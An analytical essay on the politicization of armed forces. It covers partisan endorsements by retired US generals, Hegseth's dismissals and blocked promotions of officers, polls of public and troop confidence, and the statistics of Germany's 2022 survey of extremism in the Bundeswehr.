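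Defenders also argue that voters benefit from the expertise of people who have run wars. This argument is stronger for a general who explains why a proposed troop withdrawal would fail than for a list of 500 names. Voters can assess the general's reasoning, but the list gives them almost nothing, especially when the other side has its own. Urben (2020), in *Generals Shouldn’t be Welcome at These Parties*, makes a similar distinction. She does not object to retired chairmen criticizing the use of troops against peaceful protesters in 2020, because they were speaking about the proper use of force, not endorsing a candidate.

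The hardest argument to answer is that officers have a duty to warn the country about a dangerous candidate. Axios' *Over 700 national security officials endorse Harris for president* (2024) reports that the 2024 letter for Harris said each generation has a responsibility to defend democracy. The letter's organizers described the election as a choice "between democracy and authoritarianism" in National Security Leaders for America's *741 Bipartisan National Security Leaders, Including Over 230 General and Flag Officers*. The letter for Trump warned of "socialism and authoritarian cultural Marxism" and appealed to the Constitution.

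An exception that lets retired generals endorse candidates in an emergency won't restrain anyone who is sincerely alarmed, and both sides can claim an emergency without both being right. In *Generally Speaking*, Brooks, Robinson and Urben (2024) worry that such speech, even in good faith, encourages Americans to think the military can and should protect democracy for them.

The argument for a duty to warn is more convincing when the officer has seen something that voters have not. Feaver observed in WGBH's *Nearly 500 National Security Experts Endorse Biden for President* (2020) that some signers had held senior positions under Trump and were presumably reacting to what they had witnessed. Such people have the most useful information, but their endorsements are also the most likely to make a president suspicious of the next generals. If they described particular events without endorsing anyone,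 voters would still learn what they knew, though presidents might resent that too.

### Proposed remedies

If most retired officers endorse candidates because friends ask them to, friends might also persuade them to stop. Griffiths proposes that 1,000 retired flag officers, about one in seven, sign an open letter against such endorsements and release it in the June before an election. Golby and colleagues suggest excluding prominent endorsers from private briefings, mentoring and consulting work with the military. They also suggest that the two campaigns agree to keep retired officers off convention stages, much as they negotiate the rules for debates.

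Public appeals by former chairmen have had little effect so far. Endorsements fell in 2016, when several chairmen spoke out, but Griffiths attributes most of the drop to Trump's unusual candidacy, and the numbers rose again in 2020. Miller expects peer pressure to keep failing. Urben would focus on serving officers, since the next retired generals will come from among them.

Researchers could test Griffiths's idea cheaply by sending the open letter to a random half of the 7,500 retirees. If 6% of those who weren't sent it endorsed someone, the test would reliably detect a fall to 4.5% among recipients. Retired generals talk to each other, so some of the letter's effect would spread to the other half, and the test would understate that effect.

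The mildest remedy Miller considers is requiring endorsers to include a disclaimer that they do not speak for the military. The 2020 experiment gives little reason to expect this to work, because naming retired officers had about the same effect on voters as naming serving members. An explicit disclaimer might work better than the word "retired", but campaigns would have a strong incentive to make it inconspicuous.

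Campaigns want these endorsements because of the signers' rank, so limiting its use would make the endorsements less valuable. If few voters recognize a retired admiral's name, a letter without titles does little for a candidate. Such a limit would be hard to enforce, since journalists would probably keep using the titles and old photographs in uniform are easy to find.

As a last resort, Miller proposes that Congress require officers who accept a first star to promise not to endorse partisan candidates for eight years after retiring, a period that covers two presidential elections. Judges and civil servants already face restrictions on endorsements, and retired flag officers may not lobby their former service for one or two years. The promise would have kept Selva from endorsing Biden about a year after retiring, but it probably would not have affected most signers of the 2021 letter, who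 had been retired for decades. It would restrain the people whose endorsements presidents have most reason to resent, which fits Bayne's finding about trust.

It would also silence the people with the most recent knowledge of a president's conduct. A judge blocked Hegseth's punishment of Senator Mark Kelly, but courts might uphold the enforcement of a voluntary promise. The government would still decide whom to pursue, and an administration could use the rule for partisan ends by punishing only its critics.

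Lee's approach, which requires no law, is to ask new one-star generals to consider whether a campaign wants them for their experience or their title, what effect they expect their endorsement to have, and what example they hope to set. No published study has tested whether generals who consider these questions at that rank are less likely to endorse later.

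## Public opinion and the dispute over politicization

Civilians as well as officers politicize the military, for example when campaigns ask retired generals for endorsements. Americans disagree about who is most responsible, and since 2025 the argument has centered on Pete Hegseth's removal of generals and admirals.

### Politicians, officers and the public

Urben puts most of the blame on civilian politicians, who use the military's prestige to win elections. At the Republican convention in 2000, Dick Cheney promised service members "a commander in chief they can respect". Soon after the 2016 election, Donald Trump told a military audience, "you liked me and I liked you." In 2020 both presidential campaigns ran advertisements showing uniformed officials who had not agreed to appear. Two years later, the White House deliberately placed two Marines in dress uniform behind Joe Biden for a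 speech about threats to democracy.

Members of Congress have also drawn officers into political disputes. Senator Tommy Tuberville blocked all promotions of generals and admirals for eleven months to protest the Pentagon's policy of paying for service members to travel for abortions. This delayed the promotions of more than 400 officers, none of whom had made the policy.

Urben also blames officers for endorsements, for insulting posts, and for assuming that presidents should routinely defer to the military on the use of force. She blames the public for failing to understand the nonpartisan norm or rejecting it. In her view, people want the military to side with their own party and consider it nonpartisan when it seems to do so.

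In June 2025, Trump and Hegseth gave partisan speeches to a large crowd of soldiers at Fort Bragg. The soldiers cheered a line about "woke garbage" and booed references to Biden and the governor of California. In Defense One's *The military must remain nonpartisan. America depends on it* (2025), Urben mainly faults the soldiers' leaders for not preparing them. She also warns against concluding that the whole force supports Trump, since the crowd may not have been representative.

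Urben describes a slow, steady erosion of norms over about 35 years. Rosa Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, disagrees, at least about the years since the September 11 attacks. She finds the record "complex and sometimes contradictory" rather than moving in one direction. The surveys of officers give Brooks some support, because fewer officers approved of retired generals' political speech in 2017–20 than in 2009.

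Urben's ranking of the three groups is a judgment, since there is no common scale for comparing a president's speech with an admiral's endorsement. But her examples show that both parties have used the military in this way and that officers often had no say in it.

### The administration's case

Trump and Hegseth say that earlier leaders brought a political agenda into the military and that they are removing it. Trump promised during the 2024 campaign to fire the top generals because "you can't have a woke military." Hegseth believes that political correctness weakened the military's fighting spirit, a view that Brookings' *Pete Hegseth’s faux diagnosis of a crisis in America’s warrior spirit* (2025) disputes. He has also said that people "weaponized" equal opportunity programs, according to Nevitt (2026), in *Can the Secretary of Defense Remove Admirals from a Promotion List?*

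Some of the complaint is about promotions. In a 2024 book, Hegseth called Admiral Lisa Franchetti, the first woman to lead the Navy, "another inexperienced first". He made a similar charge about General Charles Brown, the first Black chief of staff of the Air Force. Both officers have since lost their jobs. The Nation (2025) replied that Franchetti had served 40 years and commanded aircraft carrier strike groups, and that Brown had flown more than 3,000 hours, 130 of them in combat.

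The administration's supporters can also point to what senior officers said in public. In June 2021 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended teaching about systemic racism while the parties were fighting over the subject. Urben acknowledges that critics often objected less to what Milley said than to the country's top officer volunteering political messages at all. An officer who argues for a disputed social policy helps the party that favors it, even if he doesn't intend to.

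This is a fair criticism of Milley, but it does not extend to every officer who carried out a diversity policy under Biden, because the nonpartisan norm required them to do so. A new president who dislikes such policies can cancel them without punishing the officers who followed them. Urben accepts that a president may also choose his own senior advisers, so the dispute is mostly about Hegseth's reasons for removing officers.

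### The dismissals since 2025

The published totals cover different things. Urben counted fifteen firings in Trump's first eight months. By June 2026 Hegseth had forced out more than two dozen senior officers, according to Schmitt's *Combat Experience as a Strategic Resource* (2026). In October, Robbins's *Pete Hegseth's Campaign to Remake the U.S. Military* (2026) gave a figure of more than eighty generals and admirals, or 10% of the most senior officers, but this included blocked promotions as well as firings, so it does not mean that firings had risen fivefold since Urben's count. A month later, James Lindsay put the blocked or delayed promotions alone at eighty or more in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Hegseth's Unmaking of the U.S. Military* (2026).

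Officials have seldom explained individual dismissals. One exception came the day after Trump's inauguration, when the acting secretary of homeland security fired Admiral Linda Fagan, the Coast Guard's commandant, allegedly for focusing too much on diversity. But Linda Robinson writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The War on Military Talent* (2026) that a disproportionate number of women and Black senior officers lost their posts "without any stated cause".

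Without official reasons, outsiders have to rely on press reports, which can conflict. Hegseth fired General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, in April 2026. According to the Itemlive commentary *Hegseth's meddling with promotions tarnishes leadership and endangers the country* (2026), George had raised concerns about Hegseth's interference in promotions. The New Republic cites a Washington Post report that George had been slow to end investigations of Army aviators who flew low over the singer Kid Rock's mansion. Both accounts could be true, and either would be a poor reason to fire a general, but neither concerns his party affiliation.

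The reports about promotions come closer to describing a political test. NBC News, as quoted in The UnPopulist's *Hegseth Blocks Merit-Based Promotion of Women and Minority Servicemembers*, reported that Hegseth had blocked or delayed promotions for more than a dozen Black and female officers. Some people attributed this to the officers' race, sex or perceived ties to Biden's policies. Greg Jaffe, who covers the Pentagon for the New York Times, told Robbins that a speech for Black History Month or a panel on women in the military could count against an officer. Senior military officials could not recall an earlier defense secretary removing individual names from a vetted list, according to *Hegseth Removes Black and Female Officers From Promotion List*, an analysis by GIWPS, a Georgetown University institute.

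In The Bulwark's *America’s Generals Shouldn’t Face Political Loyalty Tests*, Mark Hertling, a former commander of the U.S. Army in Europe, discusses the case of Dave Butler, an Army officer chosen for promotion to brigadier general. Hegseth reportedly asked the Army secretary to take Butler off the promotion list because of his association with Milley and other leaders Hegseth dislikes, according to AlterNet's *MAGA loyalty tests are hurting the military*. Hertling argues that such decisions replace merit with perceived loyalty, and that officers will respond by choosing "safe" assignments.

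Michael Smith, a retired rear admiral, made a related point to Lindsay. He said that officers carry out one president's lawful policies and then support the next administration. "That's the strength of the military," he said. Smith founded the group that organized the 2024 letter endorsing Kamala Harris, so he is not a neutral witness. His argument still holds up, because it would apply equally to a Democratic secretary who punished officers for carrying out Trump's policies.

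Other critics emphasize ideology. Brooks, De Bruin and McLauchlin (2026) argue in *How Hegseth’s Ideological Transformation Has Damaged the U.S. Military* that remaking the military to fit Hegseth's views threatens national security. The political scientist Barry Posen, quoted in MIT CIS's *Republican lawmakers increasingly concerned over Hegseth’s ideological military*, sees in Hegseth "a preference for people who think like him".

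Lindsay reports that more than half of the officers with blocked or delayed promotions are women or Black. Chance is a very unlikely explanation. Suppose that women and Black officers made up 20% of the candidates and Hegseth picked 80 names without regard to race or sex. He would pick about 16 of them on average, with a standard deviation of

√(80 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 3.6.

If women and Black officers made up 20% of candidates, a random selection of 80 would include about 16 of them on average. More than half of 80 is at least 41, which is about seven standard deviations above that average. Their true share of candidates may differ from 20%, but it would have to be far higher for 41 to be unsurprising.

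This is evidence of unequal treatment by race or sex, not of a party loyalty test. No one has published the party identification of the officers who lost promotions. Some are probably Republicans, since many senior officers are, and a Republican admiral could have lost her promotion for speaking on a panel about women in the Navy. The evidence for a loyalty test is mainly reports about Milley's associates and about officers who carried out Biden's policies. These reports are consistent with one another, but many rely on anonymous officials.

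Written reasons for removing officers from promotion lists would help settle the dispute over politicization, because investigators could check whether officers with similar records received similar treatment. Robinson, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Next Congress Can Repair the Military's Personnel Crisis*, wants Congress to require that removed officers be told why and be able to appeal. Senator Richard Blumenthal and others have introduced a Military Officer Promotion Integrity Act.

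Jaffe told Robbins that Brown, George and Franchetti had not spoken out after losing their jobs, which he took as a sign that the military was more resilient than he had expected. He was less hopeful about those still serving. The current chairman, General Dan Caine, reportedly tells civilian leaders whether the military can carry out a plan but not whether the plan is a good idea. Jaffe thinks Caine has taken into account "the need to survive". An officer who withholds his judgment is failing to advise, though someone who worries about officers who "insist" might welcome the restraint.

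By December 2026 the dispute had moved to Congress. Five former defense secretaries had written to lawmakers expressing "deep alarm". In November the House narrowly rejected an attempt led by Representative Thomas Massie to impeach Hegseth. According to Lindsay, the resolution did not address the changes to the officer corps. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker in the new Democratic House, has said that Hegseth should be impeached, and another attempt appears likely, according to Newsroom America's *Reagan Institute Poll Finds Americans' Confidence in Military Falls to 41 Percent* (2026). Robinson thinks the Senate is unlikely to reach the two-thirds majority needed to remove him.

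### Confidence in the military

After Trump returned to office, confidence in the military rose by 18 percentage points among Republicans and fell by 21 points among Democrats, according to Gallup's 2025 poll, which Urben cites. Few people could have learned much about the military's competence in those months, so most of the change was probably a reaction to the new commander in chief.

The opposing shifts among Republicans and Democrats would barely show in a national average. About 27% of adults identified with each party in 2025, so the Republicans' gain would add about 4.9 points to the national figure and the Democrats' loss would subtract about 5.7, a net drop of less than 1 point.

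In the Reagan Institute's annual defense survey, the share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in the military fell from 70% in 2018 to 41% in 2026, according to Seck (2026) in *America’s trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows*. The Reagan Institute reports in its *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) that this is the lowest level since the survey began, though people still trust the military more than other institutions.

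Hegseth's dismissals cannot account for most of the fall, because the share was already 45% in the institute's 2021 survey. The latest survey also took place during an unpopular war with Iran, and people may lose confidence in a military that seems to be doing badly. A more direct sign of politicization is that fewer Americans now believe the military can stay above partisan politics, but those who doubt this could be thinking of generals they consider "woke", soldiers cheering at Fort Bragg, or a president they expect to misuse the troops.

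### Whom the public wants to decide

People's views of how much power generals should have also depend on politics. *More Deferential but Also More Political* (Krebs and Ralston, 2021) reports that Democrats under Trump were surprisingly willing to defer to the military because they hoped it would restrain him. In 2013, under Barack Obama, Democrats had backed civilian authority and Republicans had favored deference. Many people therefore seem to support civilian control mainly when they like the president.

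To find out whether this was new, Krebs and Ralston repeated many of the Triangle Institute's questions in June 2021 with 913 Americans. The share of the public who agreed that high-ranking civilians rather than officers should have the final say on whether to use force fell from 53% in 1998–99 to 43% in 2021. The margin of error on the difference is about 4.5 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Americans had become more deferential to the military after two decades of largely unsuccessful wars, perhaps because they blamed politicians for the failures.

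The answers also changed by party. The table gives percentages.

| Statement | Republicans, 1998–99 | Republicans, 2021 | Democrats, 1998–99 | Democrats, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians should have the final say on using force (strongly agree) | About 30 | 15 | About 30 | 24 |
| Members of the military should be free to express political views publicly (strongly agree) | 52 | 23 | 59 | 35 |
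| The military may publicly advocate the military policies it thinks best (agree) | 89 | 69 | 78 | 71 |
| Members of the military should not publicly criticize senior civilian officials (agree) | 60 | 72 | 68 | 64 |

Some of these changes may come from the difference in survey methods. The Triangle researchers interviewed the public by telephone, while Krebs and Ralston used an online panel, and people tend to give more emphatic answers to an interviewer than online. This could explain part of the fall in strong agreement with the first two statements. It is much less likely to explain the change on the last statement, where Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions.

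Republicans were much less supportive of officers speaking out in the survey taken under Biden than in the one taken under Bill Clinton. Krebs and Ralston had expected Republicans to welcome outspoken officers under any Democratic president, as a check on him. They attribute the change to Republican politicians and commentators, who had started calling the top generals "woke". People apparently consider both who is president and which side they think the generals are on.

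In 2021, a larger share of Republicans agreed that officers should not criticize civilian leaders, which is what the nonpartisan norm requires. But if they agreed because they expected the criticism to hurt their own party, they could stop supporting the norm once they saw the generals as allies.

### Two polls of troops

Advocacy groups on opposite sides of this dispute have paid for polls of service members. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, ran one during Biden's presidency, which Fender (2023) describes in *Nearly Seven in 10 Active Service Members Have Witnessed Politicization*. Common Defense (2026), a veterans' group critical of Trump and Hegseth, released its own poll weeks before the 2026 midterms. Both polls had a headline figure of about two-thirds.

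| | Heritage | Common Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Date and president | December 2022, Biden | September 2026, Trump |
| Polling firm | Maru/Blue | Change Research |
| Respondents | 301 active personnel, alongside separate samples of the public | 731 service members, veterans and relatives |
| Currently serving | 301 | About 150 (21%) |
| Main result | 68% had witnessed some or a significant level of politicization in the military | 67% thought decisions affecting service members were for political gain, not mission readiness |
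| Who gave that answer | Active personnel | The whole sample |

The similar percentages do not show that politicization stayed the same, because the questions were different and most of the Common Defense sample was not in the military. Even if none of the serving members had agreed that decisions were political, agreement among 85% of the others would have produced an overall figure of 67%.

"Politicization" also means different things to different people. One soldier in 2022 might have been thinking of diversity training, and another of Tuberville or a sergeant who insulted Biden. Heritage counted them all together, along with those who had seen only "some" politicization. When it asked about particular issues, 80% said that allowing unrestricted service by transgender people had reduced their trust in the military. This shows that many respondents disliked the policy, but not that the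 officers who carried it out were acting for a party.

The Common Defense question is also ambiguous about who is seeking political gain. Sixty-three percent of Republicans in the sample agreed, which the group presents as evidence that even the president's supporters see a politicized military. But 74% of all respondents disapproved of Congress, so some of those Republicans may have been blaming lawmakers rather than Hegseth. Common Defense also argues that its sample did not lean against the administration, because Republicans outnumbered Democrats 47% to 35%. The party mix is reassuring, but the Republicans who responded could still be less happy with Trump than those who did not.

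The group's most quoted result is that 53% of active-duty respondents said politicization made them want to leave sooner, compared with 5% who said it made them want to stay longer. With about 150 respondents, the margin of error is at least 8 points, so the share could be anywhere from 45% to 61% even if the sample were random. Robinson cites the 53% as the share "considering separating early", which is a stronger claim than wanting to leave sooner. Many who consider leaving early will stay.

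Neither side has good evidence yet that politics is changing who serves. Hegseth says his approach to promotion helps recruiting, but Favara (2026) argues in *Pete Hegseth is rebuilding the military's 'brass ceiling'* that surveys do not support this claim. Urben, who fears that politicization hurts recruiting, concedes that the Pentagon's annual surveys had not found it among young people's reasons for not joining.

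### From public opinion to officers' beliefs

Polls of the public directly measure one part of politicization, whether people see the military as belonging to a party. The speeches and dismissals show how politicians use the military. Public perceptions and politicians' conduct can both change without any change among officers, so this evidence doesn't show what officers believe.

The published results of the polls of troops do not separate officers from enlisted people, so they cannot be used to measure officers' views. If officers made up 14% of the roughly 150 serving members in the Common Defense sample, there would be about 21 of them, and a percentage based on their answers would have a margin of error of about 21 points.

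Officers and the public have given very different answers when researchers asked them the same questions. In the Triangle study, 44% of the public thought that high-ranking officers should have the final say on using force, but only 8% of the officers agreed. Eighty-four percent of the public would have let members of the military express political views like any other citizen, compared with 40% of the officers. Estimating officers' beliefs from the public's answers would have greatly overstated how much power the officers wanted.

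## Official studies and monitoring over time

A defense ministry, unlike most outside researchers, can draw a random sample from its personnel records. Germany's ministry did so in 2022 to find out how many members of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, held extremist political views. Steinbrecher, Biehl and Leonhard report the full results in *Armee in der Demokratie* (2025) and summarize them in English in *Armed Forces in a Democracy* (2023).

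The study followed a scandal in the KSK, the army's special forces command. In 2020 a cache of weapons and ammunition was found on a KSK soldier's property, along with several far-right texts, according to the interview *Nachgefragt bei Nina Leonhard* (2025). The defense minister, Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, disbanded a KSK company after details emerged of a party at which soldiers had allegedly given Hitler salutes, according to DW's *Researchers* (2025). She also ordered the study, and in July 2020 the ministry assigned it to the Bundeswehr's own center for military history and social sciences.

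German law differs from the American norm. The Soldiers' Act requires soldiers to accept the "free democratic basic order", the core principles of the constitution, and to stand up for it in everything they do. Official doctrine encourages them to follow and take part in politics, although the act calls for restraint in party matters. A soldier who kept out of politics altogether, as George Marshall did, would meet the strictest American standard but could fall short of the German one if he stayed silent while comrades praised Hitler. The researchers therefore measured hostility to the constitution rather than party loyalty.

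### How the researchers reached soldiers and the public

In November 2022 the center sent questionnaires to 20,088 soldiers and civilian employees, whom the personnel office had chosen at random within each rank or pay group. The office chose extra people from the junior ranks, who usually reply less often. Most recipients could answer on paper or online. Another 2,600 soldiers received only a letter because they had no personal email address at work or belonged to a protected group, such as the special forces, whose conduct had prompted the study.

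| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers invited by post and email | 12,428 | 2,548 | 20.5% |
| Soldiers invited by post only | 2,600 | 167 | 6.4% |
| All soldiers | 15,028 | 2,715 | 18.1% |
| Civilian employees | 5,060 | 1,598 | 31.6% |

The English summary gives the soldiers' response rate as 20.5%, excluding those invited only by post. About half of the career officers ranked major to colonel replied, compared with 14% of the junior enlisted soldiers on fixed-term contracts. Steinbrecher and colleagues weighted the answers to match the force's actual mix of ranks, and the weighted sample also closely matched the force by sex and branch. As with the Military Times polls, though, weighting cannot correct for differences between the privates who replied and those who did not.

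For comparison, interviewers from the polling company Ipsos questioned 4,632 members of the public in person that fall. Half of them were 30 or younger, because the researchers also wanted to know who was interested in joining the military. The researchers held 18 group discussions with 101 soldiers at eight bases.

To encourage honest answers, the Bundeswehr's top general wrote to all personnel that the survey was voluntary and anonymous. Each online link worked only once. In the group discussions, the researchers separated participants by rank and told them again that they were free to leave, because this information had not always reached them. One soldier left, and another withdrew his consent afterwards, so the researchers deleted the recording.

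A wary soldier could still have doubted the promise of anonymity. The links went to personal work addresses, and the center sent reminders only to people who had not yet finished online, so its system kept track of who had. This tracking did not necessarily link people to their answers, but few soldiers could check. The questionnaire also asked about sex, age, rank group, branch and number of deployments, which together might identify someone in an unusual position, such as one of the seven generals and admirals who replied.

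### Eighteen statements and a strict cutoff

The researchers measured right-wing extremism with 18 statements that two long-running surveys of the German public also use. Three statements cover each of six subjects, and people respond on a five-point scale from "completely reject" to "completely agree". The table gives one shortened statement on each subject, with the percentage who agreed.

| Subject | Sample statement | Soldiers | Public |
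|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | Germany needs a single strong party that embodies the whole people | 8.2 | 16.0 |
| Chauvinism | We should have the courage to feel strong national pride again | 50.6 | 36.1 |
| Playing down Nazism | Nazism also had its good sides | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Xenophobia | Foreigners come here only to exploit the welfare state | 11.5 | 25.9 |
| Antisemitism | Jews still have too much influence | 1.3 | 9.5 |
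| Social Darwinism | The stronger should always prevail in society, as in nature | 2.1 | 9.5 |

To count as consistently right-wing extremist, a person had to agree with at least nine of the 18 statements and give at least the middle answer, "partly agree, partly disagree", to the rest. Someone who agreed with 17 statements but rejected the last would not count, nor would a fierce antisemite who did not want a dictatorship. The measure therefore includes only people who hold the whole set of beliefs, who are much rarer than people who hold some of them.

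By this rule, 0.4% of soldiers, 0.8% of civilian employees and 5.4% of the public were right-wing extremists. To be counted as consistent on a single subject, a person had to agree with all three statements about it. Among soldiers, 6.4% were consistently chauvinist and 3.5% consistently xenophobic, compared with about 16% of the public in each case.

These percentages exclude anyone who skipped a statement or answered "don't know". About 2,530 soldiers remained, so 0.4% is about ten people. Given sampling error alone, the true share could be from about 0.2% to 0.7%, or between roughly 350 and 1,300 people in a force of 180,000. Steinbrecher told DW that the estimate implied "a high three-digit number" of soldiers with extremist convictions.

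Some German political scientists object that several statements measure patriotism more than extremism. Steinbrecher and colleagues share this doubt when the statements are put to soldiers, because soldiers swear to risk their lives for the country. Soldiers supported only one statement more than the public did, the call for national pride. Their support for it suggests that they were not simply rejecting everything that sounded right-wing.

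The soldiers also supported democratic principles more than the public did. Two-thirds of them consistently endorsed seven such principles, including the need for a political opposition, compared with half of the public. Even so, a third of the soldiers thought the opposition's job was to support the government rather than criticize it.

### Where soldiers place themselves

Ipsos asked the public which party they would vote for, but the soldiers' questionnaire did not include this question. The study therefore cannot show how many soldiers support the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), which had become the second-largest party in parliament by 2025.

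Soldiers placed themselves on a seven-point scale from left to right. Fifty-five percent chose the midpoint, 25% the right and 17% the left. When they placed their comrades as a group, 61% put them on the right and 3% on the left.

On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), soldiers placed themselves at 0.03 on average and their comrades at 0.27. The two averages should have been about the same if everyone had answered accurately, because each soldier is also somebody else's comrade. Steinbrecher and colleagues suspect that some soldiers placed themselves in the middle because it was the safe answer. Soldiers may also have misjudged one another, since a few outspoken people on the right can make a whole unit seem right-wing. The force is further to the right than the self-ratings suggest if soldiers were hiding their views, but not necessarily if they were misjudging their comrades.

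### Does the gap between soldiers and the public hold up?

More than 80% of the soldiers did not reply. For the whole force to match the public's 5.4%, about 6.5% of those who did not reply would have to be extremists:

0.181 × 0.4% + 0.819 × 6.5% ≈ 5.4%.

This is 16 times the rate among the soldiers who replied, but only a little above the rate among the public, so it remains possible. A soldier who despises the government has a good reason to throw away a questionnaire from its defense ministry. Only half of the people Ipsos tried to interview took part, so extremists among the public may also have refused.

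Soldiers who replied may also have hidden their views. If they were really as extremist as the public, more than nine in ten of the extremists among them must have done so. Because the cutoff is strict, hiding takes little lying. An extremist could answer 17 statements honestly, reject the one that calls for a "Führer", and drop out of the count.

Such small evasions affect the average answers less. On a scale from −1 (rejecting everything) to 1 (agreeing with everything), soldiers averaged −0.68 and the public −0.52. This difference also favors the soldiers, but is far less dramatic than a ratio of 13 to one.

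The questionnaire included six items designed to detect people who describe themselves too favorably. Soldiers who played down their own faults reported less extremism, and this correlation (−0.20) was stronger than for any of the study's other political scales. Steinbrecher and colleagues conclude that they probably underestimated extremism in the Bundeswehr, though they cannot tell by how much.

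The effect of the different survey methods is harder to judge. People usually admit more on paper or online than to an interviewer, which would make the public look too moderate and the gap too small. But the soldiers were answering their employer, which may have made them more guarded. The gap probably also looks too small because 87% of soldiers are men, and men are more inclined to right-wing extremism than women.

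The low figure for soldiers is more puzzling because, among people aged 30 or under in the public survey, those with more extremist views were somewhat more interested in becoming soldiers. The correlation was only 0.16, but the link remained after the researchers controlled for demographic traits, other political attitudes and career motives. If the Bundeswehr attracts extremists, they must be kept out, change their views, leave or learn to keep quiet. Steinbrecher told DW that not everyone who is interested applies, and not every applicant is accepted. Military counterintelligence has checked every recruit since 2017 and identified 46 people as possible security risks in 2022, but nobody knows how many others the checks deterred from applying.

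Anke Hoffstadt, who studies the far right at the University of Applied Sciences in Düsseldorf, called the study academically sound but urged people to read it critically. She told DW that the researchers "are within the structure they are looking at". She pointed out that by 2022 everyone in the Bundeswehr knew they were under scrutiny, and warned that the small percentage could be only the visible part of a larger problem. Steinbrecher conceded that respondents can tick whatever they like, and said the team had built in checks to gauge the size of any underestimate.

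Leonhard says that a number of the soldiers who took part in the pretests and group discussions had raised the same problem, doubting that people would answer truthfully. She replies that combining several methods makes the findings more robust.

Using more than one method helps only if the methods have different weaknesses. The group discussions took place among colleagues, with a Bundeswehr researcher in the room, so a soldier with something to hide had even more reason to be careful there. A list experiment would not have settled the matter either. With 2,500 soldiers, its margin of error would be about 8 points, larger than the gap between soldiers and the public.

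Extremist views are probably less common among German soldiers than among the public, since soldiers gave more moderate answers on nearly every statement and on the separate questions about democracy. But the ratio of 13 to one depends on about ten people, a strict cutoff and soldiers answering their own ministry honestly.

### What soldiers noticed

The researchers also asked what soldiers had seen around them, which is easier to admit. In the previous twelve months, 26.7% of soldiers had noticed at least one of six kinds of incident, such as extremist remarks, far-right music or extremist messages in a group chat. Right-wing remarks were the most common, noticed by 16.1%. Some of the other incidents involved left-wing or religious extremism. Among civilian employees, 17% had noticed at least one incident.

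The 26.7% may seem to contradict the 0.4%, but, as with the insulting posts in Urben's survey, a few offenders can account for many sightings. If 0.4% of soldiers are extremists and each soldier knows 77 others chosen at random, the chance of knowing at least one extremist is

1 − 0.996⁷⁷ ≈ 27%.

The two figures are compatible, but neither confirms the other, because a person can make racist jokes without holding the full set of extremist beliefs, or hold those beliefs without voicing them.

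Regulations require soldiers to report such incidents, but for most kinds, respondents said that no more than a quarter of the cases they had noticed were reported. The exception was extremist content in chats, where 42% of cases were reported. Leonhard explains that soldiers often settle less serious cases among themselves because reporting everything would damage the comradeship that the military also demands of them. In her view, this sometimes resolves a conflict well but sometimes covers up misconduct.

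In the group discussions, many soldiers treated politics as a danger. They were unsure what they could say, to whom and where, so saying nothing seemed safest. An outside observer could easily mistake this silence for a strong nonpartisan norm, but soldiers who keep quiet out of fear may start talking once silence seems riskier than speaking.

### Why earlier figures do not make a trend

Earlier German research on officers' politics relied mostly on surveys of young officers at the Bundeswehr's universities. Steinbrecher and colleagues report that Bonnemann and Hofmann-Broll (1999) found these officers to the right of civilian students. But Bulmahn and colleagues (2010) found that student officers were less likely than young civilians to support the goals of the "New Right", a loose network that ranges from national conservatives to extremists. In their 2007 data, 13% of the student officers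 supported at least four of six such goals, compared with 26% of young civilians.

The 2022 study repeated the six questions. By the same rule, 8.4% of soldiers and 26.6% of the public supported the goals. The military figure was a third lower than in the earlier survey, while the public figure was the same. Steinbrecher and colleagues warn against treating this as a trend, because the earlier survey covered officers at university and the later one covered all ranks.

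Official records can be just as hard to compare. Military counterintelligence handled 1,242 suspected cases of right-wing extremism in 2021 and 773 in 2022, but it changed its counting method between the two years. Even with a constant method, more reports could mean more extremism or more willingness to report it. Eva Högl, the parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, attributed an earlier rise to greater willingness to report.

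Researchers have also borrowed questions from studies in other countries. Okros, Hill and Pinch adapted the Triangle Institute's questionnaire for Canadian officers, and the German team took some of its questions about soldiers' political role from Bryant, Swaney and Urben. Shared questions let researchers compare countries, though translation can change what a question means. For example, German doctrine encourages "political" activity, which Americans customarily distrust.

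### What tracking change would require

To follow officers' attitudes over time, researchers would have to ask the same questions of the same kind of sample at regular intervals. The waves should cover presidents of both parties, since officers' views on advising and insisting seem to depend on who is in office. They also need enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a share *p*₁ to a share *p*₂, each wave needs about

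*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

answers, where 7.84 is the square of the 2.8 standard errors used earlier for experiments. For a rise from 30% to 35%, this is 7.84 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or about 1,370. The table also shows how many people researchers would have to invite if 18.1% replied, as in Germany.

| Change to detect | Answers per wave | Invitations per wave |
|---|---|---|
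| From 30% to 40% | 350 | 1,950 |
| From 30% to 35% | 1,370 | 7,600 |
| From 30% to 33% | 3,750 | 20,700 |
| From 0.4% to 0.8% | 5,840 | 32,300 |

The German sample was large enough to track ordinary opinions but not to detect a doubling in the number of extremists. None of the American war college surveys reached 1,370 officers in a single wave. To reach that number, several colleges would have to survey their students together, or the Pentagon would have to supply a random sample of the officer corps.

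Measuring change takes far fewer people if the same ones are interviewed again, because most people's opinions change little between waves. If the correlation between a person's first and second answers is 0.8, interviewing about 275 people twice would measure change as precisely as interviewing two separate samples of 1,370 each. The German questionnaire included a code that would let researchers match a person's answers in a later wave. But a panel misses people who join the military after the first wave, and linked answers make individuals easier to identify.

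Regular surveys also produce false alarms. If researchers test for a change every year at the usual 5% level, they have roughly a 40% chance of finding at least one over ten years, even if attitudes haven't changed. They should decide in advance how large a change must be to matter, and wait for a second survey wave to confirm any change they find.

The hardest choice is who should run the survey. Because the German center belongs to the Bundeswehr, it could get a random sample of 20,000 people and a letter of support from the top general. A university could have promised more independence but might never have received the list of personnel. As a compromise, the personnel office could draw the sample and forward the invitations while an outside body collected the answers, which would keep individual answers from the military and names from the outside body.

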